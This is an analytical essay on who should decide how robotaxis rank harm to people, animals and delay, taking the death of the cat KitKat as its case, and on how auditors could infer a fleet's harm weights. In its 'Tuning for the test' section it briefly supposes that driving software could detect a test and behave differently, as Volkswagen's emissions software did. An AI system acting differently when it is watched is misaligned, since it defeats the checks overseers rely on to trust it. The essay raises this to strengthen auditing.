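Companies make all three decisions now, mainly because nobody else does. They have a strong claim to decide the engineering. After KitKat died, industry experts told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that automated vehicles carry no sensors underneath because dirt would quickly make the sensors useless. A law requiring them would have made companies pay for equipment that soon stopped working.

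The same experts thought Waymo should have anticipated the problem. Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, said that robotaxis lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She also said the cars have no memory, which is probably too sweeping, since tracking software usually keeps an object on its map for a while after losing sight of it, for a length of time that someone at the company chooses. Cummings also cited a 2023 incident in which a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's licence, and Cruise paid her a large settlement.

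Companies also have to please their customers. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (*The Ethical Knob*, 2017), like Singer and Tse, expect this market pressure to lead companies to favour passengers. Cruise's experience shows that a robotaxi company has reasons to resist that pressure, since it also pays for injuries to people outside the car and a regulator can shut it down. Neither reason gives it much incentive to protect an animal such as a cat.

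The other complaint is secrecy. Waymo declined to give Mission Local any video of KitKat's death and did not answer further questions about it. It is more open than its rivals in some respects. According to *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police public transit* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, Waymo has supported having federal regulators collect more data from every company, including miles driven. But mileage data wouldn't show how a vehicle's planning software ranks harm to a cat.

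Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has suggested that companies alone should not set the level of risk. Asked at a conference in October 2025 whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot, she said it would. Kinship's *Waymo Hits San Francisco Dog Weeks After Killing Beloved Bodega Cat* quotes her as adding that the challenge was making sure society "has a high enough bar on safety that companies are held to". Regulators have begun to set such a bar for the safety of people, but none exists for animals.

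### A dial for the passenger

Contissa and colleagues would let the person in the car set the priorities. Their "ethical knob" has three settings: altruistic (favouring people outside the car), impartial, and egoistic (favouring the passengers). The engineer Jason Millar had already argued that a machine that makes moral choices acts as its user's proxy, so designers should leave those choices to the user where they reasonably can.

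There is also a legal argument for letting passengers set the priorities. A driver who kills someone to save her own life may be able to plead necessity. Many legal systems might refuse a programmer that defence because he is in no danger. A passenger who used a knob to set the car's priorities in advance, knowing that her own life could be at stake, arguably keeps that defence. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, which proposes such a knob, makes the stronger claim that only the passenger should decide, and that cars should have no built-in answer to such dilemmas.

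Because real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and the life of a person outside gets 1 − x. If the car can endanger one or the other, it compares

x × chance that the passenger dies

(1 − x) × chance that the other person dies

and takes the option with the lower score. In their example x is 0.6, swerving carries a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course carries a 90 percent chance of killing someone else. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying 0.36, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk were 70 percent, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay, although a planner with equal weights would still swerve.

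Under the formula, the car accepts a risk to its passenger only if that risk is less than (1 − x)/x times the other person's. The table shows this limit for cases where staying on course would certainly kill someone outside the car.

| Weight on the passenger's life | Largest risk to the passenger the car would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues recognize the problem with the settings in the bottom rows. At 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2 percent risk. They think each legal system should cap how selfish a setting can be, doubt that necessity would excuse such an extreme one, and expect insurers to charge more for it. They also agree with the philosopher Patrick Lin that a manufacturer that offered an illegal setting on the knob would share the liability.

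Gogoll and Müller, in a 2016 paper that Contissa and colleagues discuss, reply that personal settings lead to results nobody wants, and that a single compulsory setting is in everyone's interest. Suppose, as above, that swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, staying has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, and each of us is equally likely to be either. If all cars are impartial, they swerve, and a person's chance of dying in such an encounter is 25 percent. If all cars are selfish, it is 45 percent. But a person who chooses the selfish setting while everyone else stays impartial has no risk, and a person who stays impartial while everyone else is selfish has a 70 percent risk. So everyone has a reason to choose the selfish setting, even though they are all worse off when everyone does.

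Higher premiums would weaken that incentive, but they would also let richer people buy the right to put pedestrians in more danger. The European Union has arguably settled the question for driverless shuttles and robotaxis, since its rule against prioritizing occupants over people outside the vehicle excludes any x above 0.5.

That leaves the altruistic half of the knob, which is easier to defend, though it lets a parent choose on behalf of a child in the back seat. It also suits private cars better than taxis, because few passengers would study a moral setting for a ten-minute ride. Most would keep the default, so the company would again be setting the priorities.

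Letting riders adjust the car's priorities makes much more sense when they bear the consequences themselves. A rider could choose how long to wait for a cat to leave the road, or accept a trip that takes nine seconds longer per mile in deer country. But a slow car can delay or endanger the people behind it, so the range of settings would need limits.

### Legislators and regulators

A legislature represents pedestrians as well as vehicle occupants, and it can bind every company at once. That solves the problem with the knob, because nobody gains by defecting from a rule that covers everyone. Regulators can also act quickly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways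 due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

That order changed where the cars drive but not the planner's weights. Officials can see roads on a map but not a cost function. When legislators do write about priorities, they use phrases like "highest priority", which don't tell a programmer whether to brake firmly for a cat. More detailed laws can cause other problems. The Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), objected that a bill on robotaxis added rigid, prescriptive rules where regulators should set performance standards. This is a good objection to engineering rules, which can lock in an outdated design. It has less bearing on how to rank harms, because a performance standard can't measure harm to cats until somebody decides that such harm should be counted.

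Regulators may also be close to the companies they license. California's Public Utilities Commission voted in August 2023 to let Waymo and Cruise run taxi services in San Francisco. Mission Local notes that one of the commissioners who voted had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021. This helps explain why residents wanted a vote of their own, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong, and the injury record has since favoured Waymo.

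### Courts and insurers

Judges have one advantage over others who might set the priorities, because they know what happened in the case before them. The German court that ruled on the hare could consider the specific animal, speed and repair bill. Insurers can then use such rulings to set prices, as Contissa and colleagues hope they would for a selfish setting.

Courts can set priorities only when somebody sues. A wild animal has no owner to do so, and a cat's owner can usually recover little more than its market value and perhaps the vet's bill. The market value of a former stray is close to nothing. After one of its cars killed a cat named KitKat, Waymo offered a donation to an animal rights organisation in his honour, probably more than a lawsuit over his market value would have cost. Courts are also slow, and a fleet can repeat a bad choice in every city until a court rules.

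### The public

Everybody uses the road, including people who will never ride in a robotaxi, so there is a good democratic case for asking the public. But the answers may depend on how people are asked. The Moral Machine's players strongly preferred to save the young over the old, a distinction that the German ethics commission prohibited a year after the website opened. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did, so the commission may have been closer to public opinion than the larger Moral Machine survey was.

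One reason to prefer citizens' panels to polls is that a panel of randomly chosen people can hear engineers, bereaved families and insurers over several weekends, ask what a one-in-a-million risk means, and reject the options it was given. But a panel is still a small sample. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, a random panel of 51 would start with a majority for the less popular side about 7 percent of the time. Voters also can't remove its members. Panels therefore seem better suited to proposing a ranking than to enacting one.

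Asking the public also leaves out animals, which bear much of the harm. People have to speak for them, and those who volunteer mostly speak for pets. New York's proposed PAWS Act, for example, would raise the penalty for drivers who harm or kill a companion or service animal. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, the bill's supporters describe pets as family members, a reason for protection that doesn't apply to wild animals such as raccoons. No rally is known to have been held for the deer that a Waymo car hit at 48 mph in Burlingame.

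An official advocate with a duty to also represent wild animals would partly correct this. Critics could fairly ask who would appoint the advocate and what would happen when animals' interests conflict, as those of possums and native birds do in New Zealand. Those problems seem manageable if the advocate gives evidence but does not vote.

### What came of KitKat's death

Jackie Fielder, the city supervisor for the Mission District, held a press conference outside KitKat's shop on November 4, 2025, eight days after the collision. She introduced a resolution urging the state to let each county vote on whether to allow driverless cars. She argued that state regulation left residents little say over where the cars operate, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). The Teamsters union, whose drivers could lose work to robotaxis, joined her.

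An earlier bill, SB 915, would have kept robotaxis out of a place until its local government passed an ordinance. San Francisco's supervisors backed it in February 2024 in their *Resolution supporting California State Senate Bill No. 915* (2024). State senator Dave Cortese withdrew the bill that year after opposition in committee. According to Action Network's letter campaign *Let the People Decide*, asking for county votes instead of city votes was partly a response to the state's concern about rules that vary from city to city.

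None of the experts Mission Local contacted supported letting counties vote on whether to allow automated vehicles. Cummings called the idea a potential "bureaucratic nightmare", though she thought counties should be able to ask for particular areas to be closed to the cars. San Francisco's airport is in San Mateo County, so a vote against the cars there could end rides to the airport.

A county vote would also have been a poor way to protect cats, because it could keep the cars out but couldn't change how they treat an animal. In the IIHS comparison, San Francisco's human drivers had 0.84 more police-reportable crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. Waymo has reported about one animal collision per 18 million miles. If human drivers replaced the robotaxis mile for mile and hit no animals, the city would have about 15 extra police-reportable crashes for each reported animal collision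 it avoided. The Independent's *Elon Musk speaks out after beloved San Francisco bodega cat is killed* quotes Musk making a simpler version of this point, that "many pets will be saved by autonomy", which is plausible.

Fielder's better argument was that corporations were making choices that affect neighbourhoods "without our consent", and a low crash rate doesn't address that objection.

The No Kill Advocacy Center, an animal welfare group, wrote to the supervisors asking instead for a state law requiring automated vehicles to brake for cats and other small animals. In *A driverless vehicle killed a San Francisco cat*, its director, Nathan Winograd, called local control unlikely to pass, unnecessary and undesirable. He cited Singer and Tse for the claim that carmakers had chosen to protect only animals big enough to damage the car, and wrote that the necessary technology already existed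 but companies hadn't used it.

Unlike Fielder's request, this one concerned the ranking, but it has two weaknesses. The car that hit KitKat had been stationary, so a duty to brake would not have saved him, though a duty not to pull away might have. The letter also sets no limit on the danger to people, so such a law, taken literally, would require hard braking for a squirrel even with a truck close behind.

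In its brief public response, Waymo gave its account of the collision, offered its sympathies and promised the donation. It did not say what, if anything, it would change. Surveillance camera footage became public in December.

A year later, neither request has become law. It isn't clear whether the supervisors voted on Fielder's resolution, which would not have bound the state. Officials in San Diego have also called for local control. In January 2026, their transit board opposed the expansion of driverless cars, and a statement in the City of San Diego's *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026) demanded terms that "reflect the values of our community". The city council had passed its own resolution by September, according to The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).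 In November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, local transport officials were still asking for local control, Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

In 2026 California passed Senator Dave Cortese's new robotaxi bill, SB 1246, which responded to incidents like a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. The power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and emergency crews trying to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from his office, lists provisions including US-based remote drivers, a contact at the scene for first responders and penalties for blocking them for more than 30 minutes. None of the listed provisions mentions animals or county votes. The governor signed the bill, and it entered the statute book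 on September 30, according to *SB 1246* (2026) on the bill tracker GovBuddy.

Fielder and eight other members of San Francisco's county transport board voted in July to support that bill. They also wanted companies to publish the new data on emergency responses every quarter (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, *Resolution No. 27-01*, 2026), because the bill only required companies to give it to state agencies on request.

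### Splitting the job

KitKat's case went badly partly because the proposals didn't fit the decisions that had to be made. Fielder wanted voters to decide whether the cars could run at all, Winograd wanted legislators to write an engineering rule, and Waymo kept the ranking of harms to itself.

A legislature is the best body to set the ranking, because the ranking is a moral choice that affects people who never bought a ride, and it should change slowly. After hearing from a citizens' panel and an advocate for animals, the legislature could rank people above animals, and animals above property and short delays. This ranking would fit in a paragraph of statute. It would have covered the case of KitKat the cat, because protecting a cat would take priority over departing on time.

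A regulator is well suited to setting the acceptable level of risk, because it can revise the numbers as evidence arrives. It might allow a car to take a one-in-a-million risk of killing a person to spare a cat, and add a limit for the whole fleet. If the fleet limit were one death in ten million such manoeuvres, the limit for each would fall to one in ten million, and cars would brake more gently for cats. Counties would have no veto but could ask for lower speeds or closures around a particular park or school, as Cummings suggested.

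The regulator would set what the cars must achieve, for example stopping for a cat-sized object at 25 mph on a dry road with nobody behind, and companies would still choose the sensors and software. This answers most of the Reason Foundation's objection.

The responsibilities of legislatures, regulators and companies overlap somewhat. A harm weight combines a ranking and a tolerance for risk in one number, so a regulator that limited cars to waiting half a second for a cat would in effect overrule a legislature that had ranked protecting cats above avoiding delays. Companies could unintentionally undermine both decisions by fitting cameras that fail to detect grey cats at night.

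## How an outsider could audit the weighting

If a legislature ranked protecting cats above avoiding short delays, someone would have to check whether the cars followed that ranking. Companies don't publish their cost functions, and a network that learned from recordings has no written weights for each outcome, so an auditor has to use other evidence. Anyone can download crash reports, but staged tests require a car or a simulator, and driving logs and source code require the company's cooperation.

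Nobody seems to have published an audit of how a commercial robotaxi weighs harm to people against harm to animals. But several audits from 2025 and 2026 examined other aspects of driving, and their methods would mostly apply here too.

### Counting crashes by victim

The simplest method is to count collisions with each type of victim and divide by miles driven. Teoh and colleagues did this for people. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, they found one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, which is 0.24 times the human rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the cars could be much safer for pedestrians than human drivers are, or more dangerous. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four such crashes on average, and would have had one or none by chance about one time in 13. For cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69.

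Animal reports are also rare, at one per 18 million driverless Waymo miles. Suppose another company's cars hit animals less often, and both fleets drive the same number of miles. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the auditor needs roughly this many collisions in the worse fleet:

collisions = 7.85 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the better fleet's collision rate divided by the worse fleet's.

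| Better fleet's rate, compared with the worse fleet's | Collisions needed in the worse fleet | Miles needed from each fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 20 | 370 million |
| half | 49 | 880 million |
| four fifths | 355 | 6.4 billion |

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would reach 880 million in mid-2029. By then Waymo would have changed its software many times, so the total would combine miles driven by planners no longer in use.

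Deaths take far longer to measure. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives a formula for the distance a fleet must drive without a single failure to show that its failure rate is below a target:

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) × safety factor ÷ target rate

To show with 95 percent confidence and a safety factor of 2 that its cars meet a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, a company would need to drive them 844 million miles without a failure. Crash records suggest that nearly 80 Americans a year die after swerving for an animal, or about one death per 40 billion miles. To show at the same confidence that its cars do better, a company would need 120 billion miles without such a death, even with no safety factor.

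*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. It compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, drawn from every company that files federal crash reports, with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A planner that often left the road to spare animals would raise that share, so this is weak evidence that driverless cars don't. Many human single-vehicle crashes involve drunk or sleepy drivers. Automation removes those crashes, and that drop could hide a fair number of swerves.

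The narratives in the reports cause problems too. Jang used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' narratives. In at least 7.5 percent of injury crashes and 46 percent of crashes with police involvement, the narrative never mentioned the injury or the police. A search of the narratives for "dog" would presumably also miss some crashes involving dogs.

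Waymo (2025) explains in its data notes that the June 2025 change to the federal rules removed the address, the postcode and whether police were investigating from the report form. Because of the new damage thresholds, Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with human drivers' rate. It also reclassified three collisions with small animals as changing the car's speed by less than 1 mph, a category that can't include motorcycle crashes, whatever the change in speed. This is a reasonable way to sort crashes by danger to people, but it doesn't measure harm to small animals, because hitting a cat barely slows a car even if the cat is badly injured.

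For companies other than Waymo, an outsider usually can't do even this much. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about its driver-supervised system, states that the company can't currently break down its fleet-wide data by traffic, weather, lighting or scene difficulty. Without a breakdown by lighting, nobody can compare how the cars treat animals by day and by night.

### Changing only the object

In a matched test, the tester keeps the road, speed and distances fixed and changes only the obstacle: a child dummy, a dog, a deer, then a cardboard box. The tester records when the car starts braking, how hard it brakes, how far it moves sideways and how much room it leaves. If the car hits the child dummy in 10 percent of runs and the dog in 30 percent, about 60 runs with each are enough to detect the difference.

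In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into formal rules. Under one rule, when a person and a pet are both in the scene, the car must be less likely to hit the person. They tested the driving software built into a commercial simulator, VIRES VTD, at speeds too high for it to avoid a collision, such as 100 km/h. With a pedestrian and a boar on a crossing, the software hit the pedestrian. With a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane, it tended to hit the girl.

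The paper gives no hit rates for these scenes and doesn't mention swapping the victims' positions. The tester should run every scene a second time with the two swapped, because software that always steers into the left lane will hit whoever is standing there, however it weights them. The rule also needs rewording, because a car that stops short of both victims breaks it as written. A zero chance of hitting the person isn't lower than a zero chance of hitting the pet.

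The most thorough of the recent audits took place at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, without using knowledge of its code. In simulation, they checked 14 driving skills and graded each scene by comparing how hard the car would have to brake with how hard human drivers brake in similar situations. They ran every scene three times and counted a single collision as a failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. They also tested a Tesla on the track with a 2024 version of its driver-supervised software, and it passed both tests.

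Autoware never hit a person in 50 tests at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79 percent of tests where the person crossed somewhere else. Both tests involved a person, so the weight given to harming people can't explain the difference. More likely, the software was slow to detect or predict someone crossing in an unexpected place. A tester who had used a child at the crosswalk and a dog elsewhere might have concluded that Autoware gave no weight to harming dogs.

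Liu and colleagues also measured a crash rate without driving millions of miles. Their simulated drivers make dangerous moves much more often than real ones do, and the calculation then gives each crash proportionally less weight. If a cut-in happens 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware crashed about once per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests involved vehicles and people but no animals. The same method would work for deer, given a realistic model of when they run into the road.

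Another test shows why the comparison object matters. In a demonstration that InsideEVs reported, The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, had a Model Y drive past a stopped school bus towards a child-sized dummy. The car struck the dummy in all eight runs. That implies a true hit rate of at least 69 percent in that scene, which is alarming for a product on public roads. But The Dawn Project didn't repeat the runs with an adult dummy, deer or box in the same spot, so the test can't show whether the software failed to detect the child dummy or gave it too little weight.

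#### Foam deer

Testers can buy some of the animal targets they need. 4activeSystems' *4activeAN* lists soft targets for roe deer, white-tailed deer, moose, wild boar, dogs and cows, which the maker says look realistic to cameras, radar and lidar. The dog target weighs 1.5 kilograms and the moose target 35, and the range has no cat. Michigan Tech's *Signature Study for Vehicle-Animal Collision Avoidance (VACA)* describes a project with Toyota to measure how real deer appear to radar and lidar, which would let testers check the deer targets against real deer.

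The targets withstand impacts at up to 50 km/h, depending on the animal. Above about that speed, steering takes less room than stopping, so in scenes where swerving is a real option, a car that doesn't swerve may destroy the target. A tester can accept the loss of some targets, build a rig that pulls them away at the last moment, or run the faster scenes in simulation.

ISO (2025) published requirements for small-child targets in August 2025, but Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* shows the ISO guidelines for animal targets as still under development.

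### Running the break-even formula backwards

Matched tests show whether a car treats a deer differently from a child. To measure the difference, an auditor can use the break-even formula in reverse. If a car swerves for an animal, the weight it gives the animal must be above the break-even weight for that scene, and if it stays in its lane, the weight must be below. Testing the car in scenes with different break-even weights therefore narrows its weight for the animal to a range between two values.

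Suppose the auditor places a soft dummy deer in the lane and a remote-controlled foam car in the next lane, moving the foam car closer in each scene. As before, each deer strike causes an average of 0.00012 human deaths, and swerving always saves the deer. The swerving risks and the automated vehicle's responses are invented for illustration.

| Next lane | Human deaths per swerve | Break-even weight | What the car does |
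|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.00002 | below zero | swerves |
| car far behind | 0.00015 | 1/33,000 | swerves |
| car closer | 0.0003 | 1/5,600 | swerves |
| car almost alongside | 0.001 | 1/1,100 | brakes in lane |
| oncoming traffic | 0.01 | 1/100 | brakes in lane |

The first row gives no information about the deer's weight, but its scene is still worth running because a car that stays in its lane even there must be doing so for some other reason. The third and fourth rows show that the car counts a deer's death as more than 1/5,600 of a human death but less than 1/1,100. Another scene with a risk of 0.0005, and so a break-even weight of 1/2,600, would narrow the range.

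However, the car acts on its own risk estimates, not the auditor's. If its estimate of the risk of swerving is a third of the auditor's, it puts the risk in the third row at 0.0001, which is less than the risk of hitting the deer. The car would then swerve even if it gave the deer's life no weight. On those estimates, the fourth row shows only that the deer's weight is below 1/4,700. The responses that seemed to show a substantial weight on the deer's life are therefore compatible with no weight at all.

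An auditor can infer the weights more reliably by using scenes whose risks are easy to estimate, or by getting the planner's own estimates from the company. Small dogs are better test animals than deer because hitting one hardly endangers the occupants, so the auditor can almost ignore that risk.

Suryana and colleagues propose something similar for their three-perspective scheme. From the trajectory a car chose, an auditor can work out which weights would have made it the best option. They suggest that authorities could use this when approving vehicles, without seeing the source code. In their overtaking example, one choice fits a region of weights, and near the edge of a region a small change in weights abruptly switches the choice. An auditor learns most from scenes close to such an edge, so they need a few rough tests first to find where to run the careful ones.

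### Recovering the weights from driving logs

Real planners don't always respond identically to the same scene. If a car swerves in 9 runs out of 10, the auditor needs a method that uses the percentages. Inverse reinforcement learning works out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its choices. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) gives a version that suits planners, because it assumes a finite set of candidate trajectories:

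chance of choosing a trajectory = e^(−its cost) ÷ sum of e^(−cost) over all the candidates

In the model, a driver is more likely, but not certain, to choose a trajectory with a lower penalty. The fitting procedure treats the candidate closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice, and searches for the weights that make all the recorded choices most probable.

For the deer, let the cost be k × (H + w × q), where k measures how consistently the car picks the cheaper option. With two candidates, braking and swerving, the formula simplifies to

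ln(swerves ÷ non-swerves) = k × (w − break-even weight)

Suppose the car swerved in 90 percent of logged encounters like the one in the third row of the table and 10 percent of those like the one in the fourth. Solving the two equations gives w = 0.00053, so a deer's death has about 1/1,900 the weight of a human death in the car's decisions. An auditor with real logs would use many thousands of choices to estimate many more weights, including those for delay and comfort.

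Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google used this method to improve its route recommendations by fitting a model of preferences to 110 million trips. They say its main weakness is that several different sets of preferences can produce the same behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) adds that if the data leave out something the traveller knew or couldn't do, the fitted preferences will wrongly include its effect.

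If the car in the deer example kept the same weight on deer but its sensors missed half of them, it would swerve in 45 percent of the encounters in the first group and 5 percent in the second. Fitting the formula to those figures gives a weight of about 1/7,800. The auditor would mistake the sensor failures for a weight four times lower than the real one.

### Reading the code, the training data and the safety case

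An auditor inside the company can avoid some of this guesswork by looking up the planner's weights, if they are explicit, along with the list of object labels and any rule against crossing lane lines. The auditor also needs to check other parts of the system, such as a perception score or an emergency-braking rule, because they can override the weights.

If a network learned from recordings, the auditor can examine its training data, for instance how many clips show a car braking or swerving for an animal, and which behaviour the training rewarded. This shows what the company was aiming for, but only tests of the network's behaviour can show whether the network learned to do it.

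The safety case shows which hazards the company considered and what evidence it accepted. If it doesn't cover animals under a stopped car, the company probably never tested for them. But the company chooses what to include, and a safety case that measures only risk to people can be complete without any figure for risk to animals.

The main advantage of inside access is that the auditor can rerun real encounters with one detail changed. In a logged scene where a dog ran out, the auditor can change the dog's label to "child", keep its position and speed the same, and run the planner again. Any change in the trajectory comes from the label, but it may reflect the planner's assumptions about how children move and how badly a collision would injure them, as well as the weight it gives them. An auditor could do this for thousands of scenes without physical dummies. An end-to-end network has no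 label to change, so the auditor would have to edit the video instead. That test is less clean because the child may also be easier or harder to see than the dog.

### Separating weight from perception

A car may hit a dog because it gives dogs a low weight, failed to detect the dog, has a rule against leaving its lane, or has a limit on how hard it may brake. These four causes can look the same to a bystander, but each needs a different remedy.

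An auditor could distinguish most of these cases with three tests on a track. In each, the car is doing 45 mph in good light and the next lane is empty. In test A, a dog dummy stands 100 metres ahead, so braking at about 2 m/s² is enough. In test B, a child dummy appears 25 metres ahead. The car can't stop in time, even if it starts braking after 0.2 seconds, but it has room to steer around the dummy. Test C is the same as B, with the dog dummy in place of the child.

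| Cause | Scene A: dog, plenty of room | Scene B: child, little room | Scene C: dog, little room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | often drives on | brakes hard and steers | drives on or reacts late |
| Ban on leaving the lane | stops | brakes hard in its lane | brakes hard in its lane |
| Comfort limit | stops | brakes gently | brakes gently |
| Low weight for dogs | stops | brakes hard and steers | brakes gently in its lane |

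A ban or a general comfort limit makes the car respond the same way to the child and the dog. A low weight for dogs or a missed detection makes the responses differ, and timing helps to distinguish these two causes. A car that detects the dog late brakes late but hard, while a car that gives dogs a low weight starts braking as promptly as it does for the child but brakes less hard. Repeating scene C in dim light and with a higher-contrast dog is another check, because visibility should change the response only if detection is the problem.

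Two cases remain difficult. A car that gives dogs zero weight would drive on in scene A, and so would a car that never detects them. Better lighting might help the second car detect the dog, but it wouldn't change what the first car does. If the car still drives on in better light, only its logs can show why. In the other case, the software lifts a comfort limit on braking for people but not for dogs. This would look like a low weight in the test, and the auditor should report it as one, because allowing hard braking only for people is a decision about how much dogs matter.

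With inside access, the quickest way to tell a perception fault from a weighting fault is to bypass the sensors and input a dog at a known position directly into the planner, with complete certainty. If the car avoids this dog but hits a foam dog that it has to detect with its sensors, the fault is in perception.

### How a fleet divides risk between occupants and others

The same methods apply to people. If a car repeatedly refuses a manoeuvre that would raise its occupant's risk of death by one in a million and lower a cyclist's by five in a million, it is weighting the cyclist's life at less than a fifth of the occupant's. A shuttle approved under the EU regulation may not weight lives this way. An authority could use such refusals as evidence of a breach if it had ruled out a failure to detect the cyclist.

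Tolksdorf and colleagues offer a usable measure for routine driving. For every version of their planner, they recorded the risk from the car's point of view and from that of every other road user. An auditor could apply the same calculation to a company's logs to see how its fleet shares risk. A fleet that never accepts slightly more risk to spare others a larger one is probably minimising its own risk. The auditor should use independent forecasts of how people move, because the company's forecasts may contain the errors that the audit is looking for.

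Crash reports are much less useful here. Their coded field gives the highest injury severity in the crash but not who suffered it. Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash; Jang found nobody inside in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes in that study, someone was hurt in 44 percent when the car was occupied and 14 percent when it was empty, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Comparing injuries inside and outside the cars would therefore make a fleet's planner look much better for occupants than it is, because many of the cars had no occupants to injure.

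An auditor can still use empty cars in staged tests by running the same scene with dummies belted into the seats and again with the seats empty. If the car takes a greater risk of hitting a barrier when empty, its planner must be giving weight to occupants. If it drives identically both times, the planner either gives occupants no weight or treats the car as always occupied.

### Tuning for the test

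Carmakers respond quickly to tests. When IIHS introduced a tougher test of automatic braking in 2024, three of the first ten small SUVs did well. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the two top ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). That is mostly good, because the test resembles real crashes. An animal test could be less useful if companies trained their systems on a particular foam deer, standing still and side-on in daylight, because a car could then pass and still hit a running deer. Software could also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's did during emissions checks on its diesel cars.

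The protocol for frontal collisions from Euro NCAP (2025), the European crash-test programme, is a partial model for an audit. The carmaker predicts how its car will perform, and the testers check the predictions with their own tests. The protocol also has "robustness layers", which vary the standard conditions. Its scenarios involve cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists, but the same procedure would work for dogs and deer. If a company's predictions were wrong in 10 percent of scenes, testing 30 scenes picked at random would expose at least one error 96 percent of the time. If they were wrong in 5 percent, the chance would be 79 percent.

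A company could tune its cars to avoid animals in every possible test scene, but doing so would more or less solve the problem of avoiding animals. A car might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. The auditor's best protection against this is to compare the car's behaviour on the track with its logs from the street.

The EU regulation and the UN rules both call for some of this evidence, but neither seems to require a company to state or demonstrate a weight. Liu and colleagues argue that the main standards and crash-test programmes don't suit driverless cars, because they focus on equipment and faults and use fixed scenarios with one expected result. A car whose software can respond differently each time needs repeated test runs and a pass mark set as a percentage.

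### What companies would have to disclose

Waymo already publishes its miles by city and a list of its crashes that researchers can match to the federal reports. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its monthly mileage and to distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only advise it. They also want limits on how much of a report's narrative a company may black out. These changes would improve the measurement of harm to people, but they would not be enough to audit the weighting.

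| Data | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Every contact with an animal, wild or owned, whatever the damage | count the squirrels and ducks that the federal rule lets companies leave out |
| Encounters in which the car missed the animal | calculate the share of encounters that end in a collision |
| Distance and label at first detection, speed before braking and at impact | separate late detection from weak braking |
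| The candidate trajectories in each encounter and their scores | use the planner's own risk estimates in the break-even formula |
| Software version | avoid averaging over different planners |
| Rules on leaving the lane, braking limits and any explicit weights | check the tests against the design |

Companies will object that the last rows expose trade secrets, and they may also fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will read a jury the value they assign to a cyclist's life. The regulator could keep the detailed data confidential and publish only the ranges, such as "a dog counts for between 1/5,000 and 1/1,000 of a person". Insurers, researchers and riders could then compare companies without seeing any code.

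Data on encounters would be the most useful disclosure for the money, because encounters are far more common than collisions. If a Waymo car met a dog or cat in the road once every 10,000 miles, for example, the fleet would have had about 10,000 such encounters in the first half of 2026, compared with a handful of reported collisions. With that much data, an auditor could compare how hard the cars brake for dogs, cats and children at the same distance after every software update, instead of waiting until 2029 to learn whether one fleet hits half as many animals as another.
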